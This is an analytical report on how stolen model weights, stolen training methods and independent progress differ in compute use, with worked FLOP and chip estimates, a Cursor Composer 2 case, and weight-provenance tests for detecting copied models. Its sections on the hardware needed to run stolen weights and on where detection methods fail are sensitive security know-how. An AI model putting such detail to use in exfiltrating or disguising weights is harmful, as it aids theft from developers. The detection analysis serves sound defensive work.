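# How stolen AI weights, stolen methods and independent progress differ in the compute they use

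## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and how compute becomes capability

The most capable AI models take very large amounts of computing power to build, so the number of advanced chips a company owns is usually a fair guide to how good its models can be. But sometimes a lab with comparatively few chips releases a model near the frontier, the level of the best models anywhere, and competitors and governments want to know how. This matters because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese models have still tended to trail the American leaders by only about half a year, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony that a Georgetown University researcher gave to a US congressional commission in April.

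Call the lab with few chips the rival lab, and the lab whose work it might have taken the source lab. The rival lab may have stolen the source lab's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and may be running that model or a modified copy of it. It may have stolen the source lab's methods and used them to train a model of its own. Or it may have made independent progress, training its own model with techniques that its staff worked out themselves or found in published research. (Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, fits none of these neatly.)

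Each explanation implies a compute signature, which is the pattern of how much computing the rival lab did, when it did it, and how capable the resulting model was. To interpret a signature, readers need to know roughly what weights and methods are and how computing produces capability.

### Weights and methods

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, uses "weights" to mean all the learnable parameters that training produces. A frontier model has a great many of them, but they fit in a set of files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model.

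Methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, calls them algorithmic insights and defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers the design of the network, ways of cleaning training data at scale, techniques for refining a model after its main training, and ways to run it faster or get better answers from it. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. Because public knowledge is excluded, a rival lab that applies a method from a published paper has not stolen it.

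Weights are a single digital object. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some methods can be passed on in a short conversation. Others, such as a complete custom training pipeline, run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

A stolen weight file gives its new owner a working capability at once, with no further research. A stolen method gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage, meaning the thief can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to its own systems, but only if it has the compute, data and engineers to train those models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that adjusts a model according to which of its answers people prefer. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model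 to deploy, but could have used it to make every language model they could train much more useful.

This argument is based on how weights and methods work, not on records of actual thefts. Within that limit it holds up well, with two qualifications. "At once" assumes the thief has enough chips to run the model, and serving a large model to many users takes a lot of them. The two thefts also overlap in one direction, because a rival lab that steals the weights may learn some of the methods that produced them.

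Written instructions for a method are often not enough to use it. Lohn gives the example of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. A thief with stolen designs would still be a long way from a working machine, because keeping one running depends on its engineers' decades of experience. Part of what a source lab knows about training probably also depends on experience, so a partial theft of methods would be worth less than a list of the stolen techniques suggests.

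### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model's weights

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Officials and companies have made many accusations of other kinds. The main one is in a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That accusation concerns the models' replies to requests, which a company can collect without access to the weights.

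Lohn lists weights, training know-how and chips among the things China may want to steal. His examples of what China has actually done are recruiting or coercing researchers, smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, and distillation.

The labs regard theft as a real threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warns of job applicants who use false identities. Defences against determined governments look weak. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a 4 December Financial Times report on security assessments that put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level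 scale for protecting weights. Level 3 is enough to keep out criminal groups, but not skilled state hackers. Anthropic disputes how the report characterises the assessments, and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Yet in its own August risk report, Anthropic said that its current safeguards do not cover nation-state attackers with novel techniques.

None of that is evidence that a theft took place. The lack of a confirmed case is not strong evidence that no theft occurred, either. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab might not notice the theft, or it might notice and not disclose it. This is why indirect evidence, including evidence about compute, is of interest.

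### From chips to a trained model

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions slightly better. Post-training then refines the model using methods that include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers, with its weights fixed.

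Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single multiplication or addition. A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, so 2N operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and there are D tokens. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens comes to about 10^26 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it costs roughly 2N for each token.

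Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, called the active weights. The number of active weights determines how much arithmetic the model does per token, and the total number of weights determines the file size and how much memory the model needs.

The rule is an approximation that works best for pretraining. It ignores some of the extra computation that very long documents require. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from, and those tokens are not in the original training text. In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, but that companies were racing to increase that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. An estimate of C that counts only pretraining is therefore likely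 to be too low for a recent model, and outsiders usually cannot tell by how much.

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each one sustains per second, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a well-run training job. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The same run needs fewer chips if they are newer, so a chip count is of little use without the type of chip.

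Few labs use all their computing on the model they release. Before and around the final training run, they test ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong and repeat others. The computing used for this work, called experiment compute, can far exceed that of the final run. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported $5.6 million of training compute for the final run of its V3 model and said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it with an outside estimate of well over $500 million for the company's total spending on hardware. The two figures are compatible because the first is the price of a single run and the second is the price of equipment that does many jobs over several years. Amodei, who runs the competing lab Anthropic, says American companies also own many more chips than their headline models needed and use the rest for research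 or for larger models that are not ready yet.

### Compute multipliers, effective compute and apparent efficiency

A model's capability depends on both the amount of training compute and how much the lab gets out of each operation, which varies between labs. Amodei calls the gain from a better technique a compute multiplier. In his example, a technique with a multiplier of 2 lets a lab train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks with a $5 million training run instead of a $10 million one. He writes that frontier labs often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

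His version is in dollars, and he counts better hardware among the things that lower the cost. Counting in FLOP is cleaner for reading compute signatures. Cheaper or faster chips, and software that keeps them busier, then change how much compute a lab can afford. Only techniques that get more capability out of the same number of operations count as more efficient training methods.

Now take one old training method as a fixed reference and give it an efficiency of 1. A lab whose methods reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute has an efficiency, A, of 9. Multiply that by the training compute the lab actually spends and the result is its effective compute:

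E = A × C

Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. The old method has to stay fixed as the reference because methods keep improving, roughly threefold a year by the RAND report's estimate, and a moving reference would hide that improvement. Experiment compute enters the formula only through A, because labs find better methods by running experiments.

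A single value of A averages over differences between tasks. Amodei himself calls numbers of this type "a crude average", because two models that perform equally well overall can be far apart on particular tasks. He claims a large lead for Anthropic's models in coding and in how they interact with users. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the general point is sound. A technique that helps greatly with mathematics and hardly at all with writing will have a different A on mathematics tests than on writing tests.

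Efficiency can also change with the size of the training run. Suppose the old method's error falls with compute as k/E^a, and the new method's error falls as m/C^b, where k, m, a and b are constants. The two models are equally good when the errors are equal, and solving for E gives

E = (k/m)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives the efficiency A, which is proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If the two methods improve at the same rate (a = b), A is the same at every scale. If b is 10% larger than a, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies A by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. A multiplier that a lab measured in small experiments may therefore grow or shrink in a large run, and a smaller lab may not get the full multiplier that a rich lab measured in a huge run.

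Outsiders never observe A directly. They can test a released model, estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it, and divide that by the training compute they think its maker used. The result is the model's apparent efficiency. If the old method would have needed an estimated 6 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model, and its maker seems to have used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the apparent efficiency is 3.

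Both numbers in that division can be wrong. If the maker actually used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true efficiency of its methods is 1.5, and the rest of the apparent gain is an accounting error. Amodei notes that even when a lab publishes its weights, outsiders can check the model's size (N in the 6ND rule) but not the number of tokens it trained on (D). The capability measurement can also mislead, because a model can score higher with no change to its weights if it uses more inference compute per question, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning. A fair comparison has to hold inference compute constant or adjust for it. If a model is built on another developer's weights, its apparent efficiency doesn't measure anyone's methods, because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train those weights.

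### An example with numbers

A worked example makes the three explanations easier to compare. The numbers are invented and deliberately round.

| | Efficiency of methods, A | Training compute, C |
|---|---|---|
| Old reference method | 1 | – |
| Source lab | 9 | 10^27 FLOP |
| Rival lab | 3 | up to 10^26 FLOP |

The source lab has trained a frontier model with an effective compute of 9 × 10^27 FLOP, which means that matching the model with the old method would have taken nine times the training compute the lab actually used. The source lab's run would occupy about 320,000 chips for 90 days on the H100 figures above, compared with 32,000 for the largest run the rival lab can carry out.

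An efficiency of 9 can come from many small improvements. Twelve improvements of a factor of 1.2 each multiply to about 8.9 if they combine without overlapping, and six multiply to about 3. The source lab's lead in methods could therefore consist of six modest techniques or a single one worth a factor of three. These two situations would be very different for a thief, although A is the same in both.

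The example assumes that A is the same for all tasks and constant between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. C includes post-training compute, while experiment compute is counted separately. The rival lab's A of 3 reflects the methods it has before it steals anything or makes further discoveries of its own.

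## What stolen weights predict about compute

A rival lab that copies the source lab's weights avoids nearly all the compute used to produce them. It does no pretraining and needs almost no experiment compute, because the finished model already reflects what the source lab learned from its experiments. The rival still has to get the model running on its own machines, do any further training it wants, and run inference. Its inference compute starts near zero and grows with use.

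### The hardware for one copy and for thousands

To run a model at a useful speed, its operator normally holds all of its weights in the chips' own memory. The smallest number of chips is therefore

chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter) / memory per chip

rounded up. The bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the operator stores each number. The usual 16-bit format takes two bytes, 8-bit takes one, and 4-bit takes half a byte. Here is the sum for 3 trillion parameters on two Nvidia chips, the recent B300 and the older H200.

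| Storage format | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | B300s (288 GB each) | H200s (141 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 6 TB | 21 | 43 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 3 TB | 11 | 22 |
| Mostly 4-bit | 0.56 | 1.7 TB | 6 | 12 |

We can check these figures against Kimi K3, a model of nearly this size whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI published in July. Moonshot's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. At four bits per parameter, it would be only 1.4 terabytes, but according to the cloud company Runpod, Moonshot kept some parts of the model in 16-bit form, which brings the average to about 4.49 bits, or 0.56 bytes. Runpod also says that eight B300s can load the model, while eight B200s, with 1,536 gigabytes between them, have slightly too little memory. A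 user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on sixteen H200s, where the weights fill about 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes.

These counts are a little higher than the table's because operators usually buy such chips in servers of eight, and because a running model needs spare memory for the text it is working on. Rounded up to whole servers, one copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model takes 8 to 24 B300s. A thief who obtained a 16-bit file could convert it to a more compact format, perhaps at some cost in quality. (Moonshot avoided much of that cost by training Kimi K3 with 4-bit storage in mind.)

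In the worked example, the source lab's training run occupied about 320,000 H100s for 90 days. If a B300 does two to three times as much arithmetic as an H100, eight B300s match 16 to 24 H100s, less than a ten-thousandth of that cluster. The gap is similar in a real training run. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) relays accounts of a talk by the chief executive of Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools. By those accounts, Cursor and SpaceXAI pretrained a model of more than 1.5 trillion parameters on over 100,000 chips. If they stored 1.5 trillion parameters as compactly as Moonshot does, the weights would take up about 0.84 terabytes and fit in a single server of eight B300s.

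A model like Kimi K3 needs at least eight chips to load, and more to serve many users efficiently. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models, lists eight GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own CPUs) as the minimum and recommends several servers for real traffic. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more chips because inference runs more efficiently on large, tightly connected groups.

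"Thousands of copies" can mean thousands of separate sets of weights in memory or thousands of tasks in progress. If each copy is a separate set of weights, 5,000 copies of a model stored like Kimi K3 fill 40,000 B300s. That equals 80,000 to 120,000 H100s, which is at least a quarter of the source lab's cluster and far more than the 32,000 that the rival lab can put into its largest run. But people who talk about thousands of AI workers usually mean tasks, and a single set of weights can serve many tasks at once. One benchmark configuration in vLLM's guide runs Kimi K3 on sixteen GB200 chips with up to 56 requests at a time. At that rate, 5,000 simultaneous tasks need about 1,440 chips, or roughly 1% of the source lab's cluster.

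Running a stolen model also takes relatively few operations. At 2N operations per token, a model with 104 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A task that produced 50 tokens a second continuously for a year would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and 30,000 such tasks would use about 10^25, a hundredth of the source lab's training compute. Real use takes more compute, because the chips also have to process everything the model reads and often sit idle while they fetch weights from memory. Still, a thief would have to process nearly 5,000 trillion tokens before its inference compute matched the 10^27 FLOP of training it had avoided.

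### Apparent efficiency without an upper limit

Suppose the rival lab spends 10^25 FLOP on adapting the stolen model, for instance to improve its Chinese or to suit it to the rival's own products, and that this leaves its overall capability unchanged. The model still matches an effective compute of 9 × 10^27 FLOP. An outsider who believes that the rival trained it from scratch, and who somehow knows what the rival spent, will calculate an apparent efficiency of

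9 × 10^27 / 10^25 = 900

The source lab's efficiency is 9, so the rival's apparent efficiency of 900 is a hundred times that of the lab it stole from. The rival's real efficiency is 3. To reach 900 without stealing, it would have to improve its training methods 300-fold, which would take a little over five years if methods improve threefold a year.

Allowing 10^25 FLOP for adaptation is generous. For a model with Kimi K3's number of active parameters, that is enough for further training on about 16 trillion tokens. A light adaptation on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP and give an apparent efficiency of 1.4 million. With no adaptation, the calculation divides by zero. The numerator depends only on how much compute the source lab used and how well it used it, so the rival's own compute use puts no upper limit on the result.

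The number of chips a rival owns sets a lower bound on its apparent efficiency. Outsiders seldom know how much compute a particular run used, but they may have a fair idea of how many chips a lab owns. They might therefore assume that the rival used all the compute it could, which in the example is 10^26 FLOP. The apparent efficiency is then 90, still ten times the source lab's. It can be lower only if the rival has more compute than outsiders think.

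Adaptation takes more hardware than running a single copy. A common training set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps corrections and running averages as well as the weights. For 3 trillion parameters, that is 48 terabytes, which takes at least 167 B300s to hold. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, had to redesign parts of its training software to handle a model of this size. But adaptation need not take long, since the rival's 32,000 H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in about nine days.

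### Composer 2, a lawful case with published figures

Cursor's coding model Composer 2, released in March 2026, offers a test of this accounting because it is known to be built on another company's weights. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described Cursor's access to the model as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. Nobody stole anything, but Cursor used its compute as a weight thief would, to train a finished model further.

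Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports the same split. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms the base model and describes the further training as continued pretraining on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. It does not give the split, so the figure depends on the company's own statement, and Cursor had an interest in making its share look large.

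The claim is at least plausible in scale. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the earlier model in the series has 32 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Kimi K2.5 probably took more in total. If 3 × 10^24 FLOP was a quarter of the total, Cursor itself used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the adaptation budget in the example. About 2,900 H100s could do that in 90 days, which a well-funded software company can afford.

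If s is the share of a model's total training compute that went into the borrowed base, then leaving the base out inflates the model's apparent efficiency by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

For Composer 2, s is about 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. Estimates of training compute are often wrong by more than that, so nobody could have detected the borrowed base from compute alone. For the thief in the example, s is 0.99 and the factor is about 100. The size of the anomaly depends on how much compute the borrower uses compared with the original developer. Cursor could use three times as much compute as had gone into its base, because the base took little compute by frontier standards. A rival lab with a tenth of the source lab's compute cannot do that with a stolen frontier model.

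Cursor's training produced large gains in the area it targeted. On the company's own coding benchmark, the base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at the command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7 when Cursor tested both models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, a gain of 8.6 points over the base model's score in Cursor's own test (65.1) but only 0.7 over the score Moonshot reported (73.0). So adaptation can make a copied model much better than its source in a chosen speciality, and an outsider who looked only at that speciality would overestimate what the borrower could do in general.

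### A step up, then a plateau

Before the theft, the rival lab's largest training run used 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying this by the lab's efficiency of 3 gives its best model an effective compute of at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the theft, it has a model with an effective compute of 9 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 30 times as much. If it releases the stolen model, its public record shows a sudden jump. The size of the jump depends on how good the source lab's model was when it was stolen, and has little to do with the rival's earlier progress.

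The step can come within weeks, because even a heavy adaptation takes the rival about nine days. The engineering time is less certain. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one commenter guessed that turning a bare list of weights into a working model could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contained. But the commenters also thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal at least part of the code. "Within weeks" is therefore a fair prediction for a thief who has both. With the weights alone, the delay could be much longer, though the extra expense would be mostly labour.

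Then progress stops, because a copied file doesn't improve. Suppose both labs' effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from better methods and threefold from more chips (the second figure is invented for the example). The rival's own training runs will take about a year and a half to grow thirtyfold and catch up with the model it stole. Until then, anything it trains from scratch will be worse than the stolen model. Meanwhile, the source lab will have moved ahead by another factor of thirty, restoring the original gap.

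The plateau ends earlier if the rival steals again or does substantial training of its own. Cursor did more training. Its next model, Composer 2.5, used the same Kimi K2.5 base, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports the company's figure that 85% of the compute budget went into further training. That implies the compute Cursor itself used rose from about three times the base model's to nearly six times. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7 to 79.8. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the company was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 8 July the two companies were ready to launch their first joint model. Each of Cursor's improvements took more compute. If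 a thief kept improving at that pace without a matching rise in compute, there would have to be another explanation, such as using the stolen model as a teacher or a researcher.

A sudden jump in a rival's capabilities is weak evidence of theft, since every lab's public record moves in steps as it releases new models. If the rival stole weights, its new model should be close to a level the source lab had already reached and far beyond what the rival's compute and known methods could produce. The rival's next releases should add little to it.

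### When the thief keeps the model to itself

Outsiders can only test models that a lab releases or sells access to, so if a rival lab uses a stolen model only on its own premises, the gain in capability won't appear in benchmark scores. The rival has good reason to keep the model private. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the source lab could easily identify its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it, and that if a government were caught, the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. Outsiders might still notice that the rival runs more inference chips than its known products seem to need, or that its later models improve unusually fast. Both have ordinary explanations, so a hidden theft may leave no usable evidence in the rival's compute use.

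*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that depicts a theft of this kind. It is a forecast, so it is evidence only of what its authors expect. In February 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the leading American company's unreleased model, which triples the speed of that company's research into better algorithms. The leading Chinese company hurries to get its copy running efficiently to speed up its own research, and does not turn it into a product.

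Chips limit what China can do with the stolen weights. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it older and harder to work with, and the project led by the Chinese company can use a little under half of that. The American company fills three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 that produce training data and uses two more to keep updating the model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, puts China about six months behind until the theft and much closer afterwards, but still behind. The public would see none of this, since neither side releases Agent-2.

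Other writers disagree about how much stolen weights are worth to someone with few chips. Banerjee thinks a thief could not make money by selling access to the model, because the lab that built it has more chips and lower costs. Even if the stolen model were unreleased and better than anything on the market, the lab could respond by releasing it. He also thinks the thief would learn little from the weights about how to train the next model. In his view, the weights would be valuable mainly if the model were unreleased and sped up AI research, for example by making its users' research five times faster.

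Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. But he thought stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, would do little for China without the methods behind it, while stealing a model able to automate AI research would wipe out any American lead. He and Banerjee largely agree on which models are worth stealing, but Aschenbrenner expects a country that was far behind to start automated research immediately, and gives little attention to how many copies it could run.

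Amodei's 2025 case for export controls depends on the same point. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. Taken literally, that would be false if China stole the weights, because a few servers are enough to run a copy. A weaker claim would still hold, that China would have the model but could not run enough of it to compete.

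How much the shortage of chips limits the rival lab depends on what it wants the stolen model for. A copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model in mostly 4-bit form fits on 24 H100s, so the lab's 32,000 chips could hold about 1,300 copies. If each handled 20 tasks at once, the lab would have more than 26,000 tasks in progress. That would be too few for a product with a hundred million users, but it would amount to a very large research staff if the model could do a researcher's job. However, running that many copies would use all the lab's chips, and AI research also needs chips for experiments. The rival would have to divide its chips between running the model and testing the research ideas it produces. The source lab would have to do the same, but with ten times as many chips it could do much more of both.

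## Traits that copied weights carry with them

Cursor accidentally revealed Composer 2's base through references to Kimi, but a copied model also inherits traits that nobody put there on purpose, in both its weights and its answers. These traits complement compute evidence because they don't depend on guesses about a lab's chips or budget. A close match between two large sets of weights also has very few possible causes.

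### Why a copy resembles its original

Before pretraining starts, software sets the network's weights to random numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and a run that begins from different ones ends with different weights, even if the data and the design are the same. The two models may answer most questions alike and still have very different weights. Someone who trains an existing model further starts from weights that still depend on its original random numbers, and usually changes them only slightly.

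The size of these models makes coincidence easy to rule out. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero, it is typically within about 1/√n of zero. One large matrix in Meta's Llama 2 7B measures 4,096 by 11,008 and has 45 million entries, so 1/√n is about 0.00015. A similarity of 0.01 would be 67 times that. Trained weights are not purely random, so a good test has to allow for regularities that training produces in every model, but the margin is very large.

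The order of the training data leaves a fainter mark. Developers normally shuffle their text, and a model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing is still faintly legible under the new.

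Other inherited traits are easier to see but are weaker evidence of copying. A copy normally has its original's architecture and tokenizer (the fixed vocabulary of word fragments). It also has the same knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, unless its new owner has trained it on later text. But anyone may use a published architecture or tokenizer, and labs that train models in the same months end up with similar cutoffs.

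A copy also repeats the original's mistakes, and may give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. This is the easiest trait for outsiders to check, since they only need to ask questions, but it is also easy to overrate.

### What a shared trait is worth

Scholars of ancient texts have long used shared errors to work out which manuscripts are related. Two manuscripts with the same strange mistake probably descend from a common source, unless scribes could easily have made that mistake independently. A shared correct word is little evidence that one scribe copied the other. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) names its test for language models after the family trees that these scholars draw.

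In terms of probability, a shared trait changes the odds that a model is a copy as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(trait if copied) / P(trait if independent)

The denominator is the base rate, or how often models with no common ancestry have the trait. A trait that every copy has is not evidence of copying if every other model has it too.

Figures from Zhang and colleagues show how much the base rate matters. They put 40 random questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, to Qwen-2.5-7B and two other models. A version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions gave the original's answer 32 times. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers class as unrelated, gave it 21 times. Each match multiplies the odds that a model derives from the original by only 32/21, or about 1.5. They then picked 40 questions on which the original was consistently and unusually wrong.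 The derived model matched on 39 and the unrelated one on 10, which is what random guessing would produce. Each match on these questions multiplies the odds by 3.9.

Shared mistakes come in clusters, so it would be wrong to multiply by 3.9 once for every match. A single bad textbook in two labs' training data could produce several shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

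Similar outputs are not reliable evidence of copying either. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' next-word predictions differed from those of Llama 2 7B. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, differed more than two models with separate random initialisations did. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested models on random prompts chosen to have no obvious continuation. The two most similar pretrained models in their benchmark still produced the same next token 64% of the time.

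Methods that compare models' internals can still make unrelated models look alike. In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested REEF, an older method that compares models' internal activity as they process text. REEF gave many pairs of unrelated models similarity scores above 80 out of 100, and a few above 95.

A model that gives another model's name makes a striking screenshot, but it is weak evidence too. The web is full of conversations with ChatGPT, and a model that has read enough of them may give that name when someone asks what it is. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found such confusion in about a quarter of 27 models. When they compared outputs, they attributed the confusion to invention by the models and found no sign that one developer had reused another's model. (Distillation can also pass on a model's name, without any theft of weights.)

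### Comparing two sets of weights

The most reliable tests compare the weights themselves. Zhu and colleagues' test is the easiest to interpret because its assumptions are explicit. Its null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from independent random initialisations, and its p-value is the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if that hypothesis is true.

To obtain it, the researchers use a symmetry in the network. Each layer contains thousands of interchangeable units, and the order in which the software numbers them has no effect on what the model computes. A random initialisation is as likely to produce one order as any other. If the researchers shuffle the numbering in the source model, the shuffled copy is therefore a model that the same training could equally well have produced. They make T such copies and compare the suspect with each of them and with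 the original. If the suspect is independent, the original has no reason to match it better than the copies do. In essence,

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get far smaller values without making billions of copies, the main version of the test pairs each unit in the source model with a similar unit in the suspect and checks whether the partners have the same position. For an independent model, the pairing would be random, and there is a formula for how often a random pairing comes that close to the right order. This gives one p-value for each layer, and a standard formula, Fisher's method, combines them:

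X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_L)

where L is the number of layers. If the models are independent, X follows a known distribution with an average of 2L. In a 32-layer model, an unremarkable p-value of 0.01 in every layer would give a combined value below 10^-30.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values. Comparing Llama 2 with four of its descendants gave p-values too small for the computer to represent, while comparing it with four unrelated models gave values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

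They also examined Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and confirmed that it was derived from Llama 2 70B. Another version of their test works across different architectures and can identify individual layers copied from one model to another, but it doesn't produce exact p-values.

Zeng and colleagues' method, AWM, has the strongest results after heavy further training. It lines up two models by their word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token), then compares the matrices that control which earlier words a model attends to. It was tested on 60 derived pairs and 90 unrelated ones. The derived models had been fine-tuned, pretrained much further, trained with reinforcement learning, extended to handle images or sound, reduced in size, or converted to a mixture of experts. AWM classified all 150 pairs correctly, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5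 out of 100.

In the longest case of further training, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens to make a coding model. The AWM score comparing the two models was still 135 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. HuRef, an older method that also compares weights, gave a difference of only 0.57 standard deviations, so it missed the relationship.

The perfect score on 150 pairs is weaker evidence than the wide gap between the scores. Even if the 90 unrelated pairs were independent trials, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, and these pairs reuse only 20 models.

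In the worked example, the light adaptation of the stolen model involves far less training than the trace has already survived in tests. The heavy adaptation uses about 16 trillion tokens, roughly three times the 5.5 trillion in AWM's longest case. The trace was still strong in that case, so it would probably survive the heavy adaptation too, but nobody has shown that.

A weight comparison can also separate copying from distillation. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, look at each block of the network, which takes in a list of numbers, works out a correction and adds it to the list. They multiply the block's weight matrices together into a single square matrix M and split it into two parts:

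M = (tr(M) / d) × I + E

Here d is the number of rows, tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training gives the I part a similar form in every model, so even unrelated models share it. As a test of ancestry, that regularity alone did slightly worse than chance. The method therefore discards it and compares the remainders, E, taking the average cosine similarity over all the blocks.

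Among small language models of about 30 million parameters, every descendant scored at least 0.855, while three distilled models averaged 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. The distilled models had learned to imitate their teachers' predictions but had started from their own random weights.

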